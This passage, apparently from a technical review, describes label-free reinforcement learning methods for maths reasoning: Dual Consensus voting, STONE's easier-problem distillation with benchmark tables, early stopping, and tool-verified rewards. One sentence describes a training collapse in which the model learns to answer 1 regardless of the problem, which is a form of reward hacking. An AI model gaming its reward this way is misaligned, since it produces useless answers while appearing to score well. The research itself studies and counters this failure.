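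*Dual Consensus* (2026) compares the votes of two versions of a model, called the anchor and the explorer. It scores each answer by the harmonic mean of its two vote shares, 2p₀p₁/(p₀ + p₁), which is high only if both shares are high. If a wrong answer has shares of 0.50 and 0.15 and the correct answer has 0.30 in both, pooling the votes selects the wrong answer (0.325 against 0.30), but the harmonic mean selects the correct one (0.30 against 0.23). In a test on Qwen3-8B-Base, pooling the two versions' votes lowered accuracy on MATH from 78.7 to 64.7 per cent, so a second source of votes can do harm if it is combined poorly with the first. The harmonic mean does not help if the same wrong answer gets the most votes from both versions.

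*Don't Peek at the Answer* leaves the vote unchanged but applies the reward only to the reasoning before the final answer, so the reward doesn't directly train the answer's tokens. This removes the easiest route to the collapse, in which the model learns to write 1 regardless of the problem.

### Agreement on simpler problems

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Simplify, Agree, Distill*, measured the limits of filtering by agreement on hard problems. Qwen3-4B answered 29,434 maths problems eight times each. On 9,218 of them, no more than six of the eight answers agreed. On 28 per cent of these uncertain problems, no answer received half of the votes. On the rest, the majority answer was wrong 31 per cent of the time. A filter that requires half of the votes would therefore correctly label only about 50 per cent of the uncertain problems, which are the ones from which the model has most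 to learn.

Their method, STONE, looks for agreement on easier problems instead:

1. For each uncertain problem, the model writes up to three easier ones. If the original asks for the sum of the fifth powers of three cosines, an easier version might ask for the sum of their squares.
2. The model solves each easier problem eight times. The method keeps up to two on which at least six answers agree, provided that agreement is higher than on the original and the answer is different. An identical answer often means that the model has only reworded the original.
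3. A fixed copy of the model, the teacher, reads the original problem together with worked solutions to the easier ones. The student reads only the original problem and writes a solution.
4. The teacher gives its probabilities for each next token in the student's solution, and the student learns to match these soft pseudo-labels.

Average agreement was 0.77 on the easier problems before filtering and 0.54 on the originals, though the originals were chosen for low agreement. The table shows the percentage-point gain in average accuracy over five maths benchmarks. In thinking mode, the model writes a long chain of reasoning before its solution.

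| Training signal | 4B model, thinking | 4B model, not thinking | 8B model, thinking | 8B model, not thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote reward (TTRL) | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| Teacher sees a majority-vote solution | +2.2 | +8.5 | +1.9 | +10.7 |
| Teacher sees the true solution | +1.4 | +5.3 | +1.9 | +8.5 |
| Teacher sees easier problems (STONE) | +2.7 | +13.2 | +3.1 | +22.7 |

The published run with true solutions limited the student's attempts to 1,024 tokens, which cut off 45 to 68 per cent of them before they reached an answer. STONE allowed 4,096 tokens, so the comparison does not show that easier problems are better than true solutions. When Chen and colleagues used the same settings for both methods on another model, Gemma 4 E4B, the two performed about equally well, which is still a strong result for a method without labels.

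Each method's score on a benchmark comes from the best of several saved versions of the model, and choosing that version requires the true answers. STONE trained for only 150 steps, so the experiment does not show whether it would collapse later. The easier problems add no outside facts, so a model with a consistent misunderstanding can get them wrong every time.

### Fixes that add outside information

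For early stopping, Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 per cent of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and chose the training step with the highest accuracy on them. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so these few labels were enough to stop before the collapse. Another version of their filter selects the easiest third of the problems by how often the model's answers are right, which requires many more labels. It worked about as well as selecting problems by agreement, which suggests that the extra labels were unnecessary for that purpose.

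*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that majority answers are wrong much more often on harder problems, and it gives more weight to answers that pass a check by an external tool. In the eight-sample example, suppose the tool confirms both solutions that reach 12, and each confirmed solution counts as three votes. The correct answer, 12, then has six votes to three for 15, so training reinforces 12. This works only if the tool's errors differ from the model's and at least one sample contains the correct answer.

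He et al. explore rewards that rely on answers being easier to check than to find. For instance, substituting a number into an equation can show that it is a solution, even if the checker doesn't know how to solve the equation. In their early experiments, a model trained with such checks kept improving and did not collapse as models rewarded for agreement or confidence had. This approach requires a reliable check, which many open-ended questions lack.
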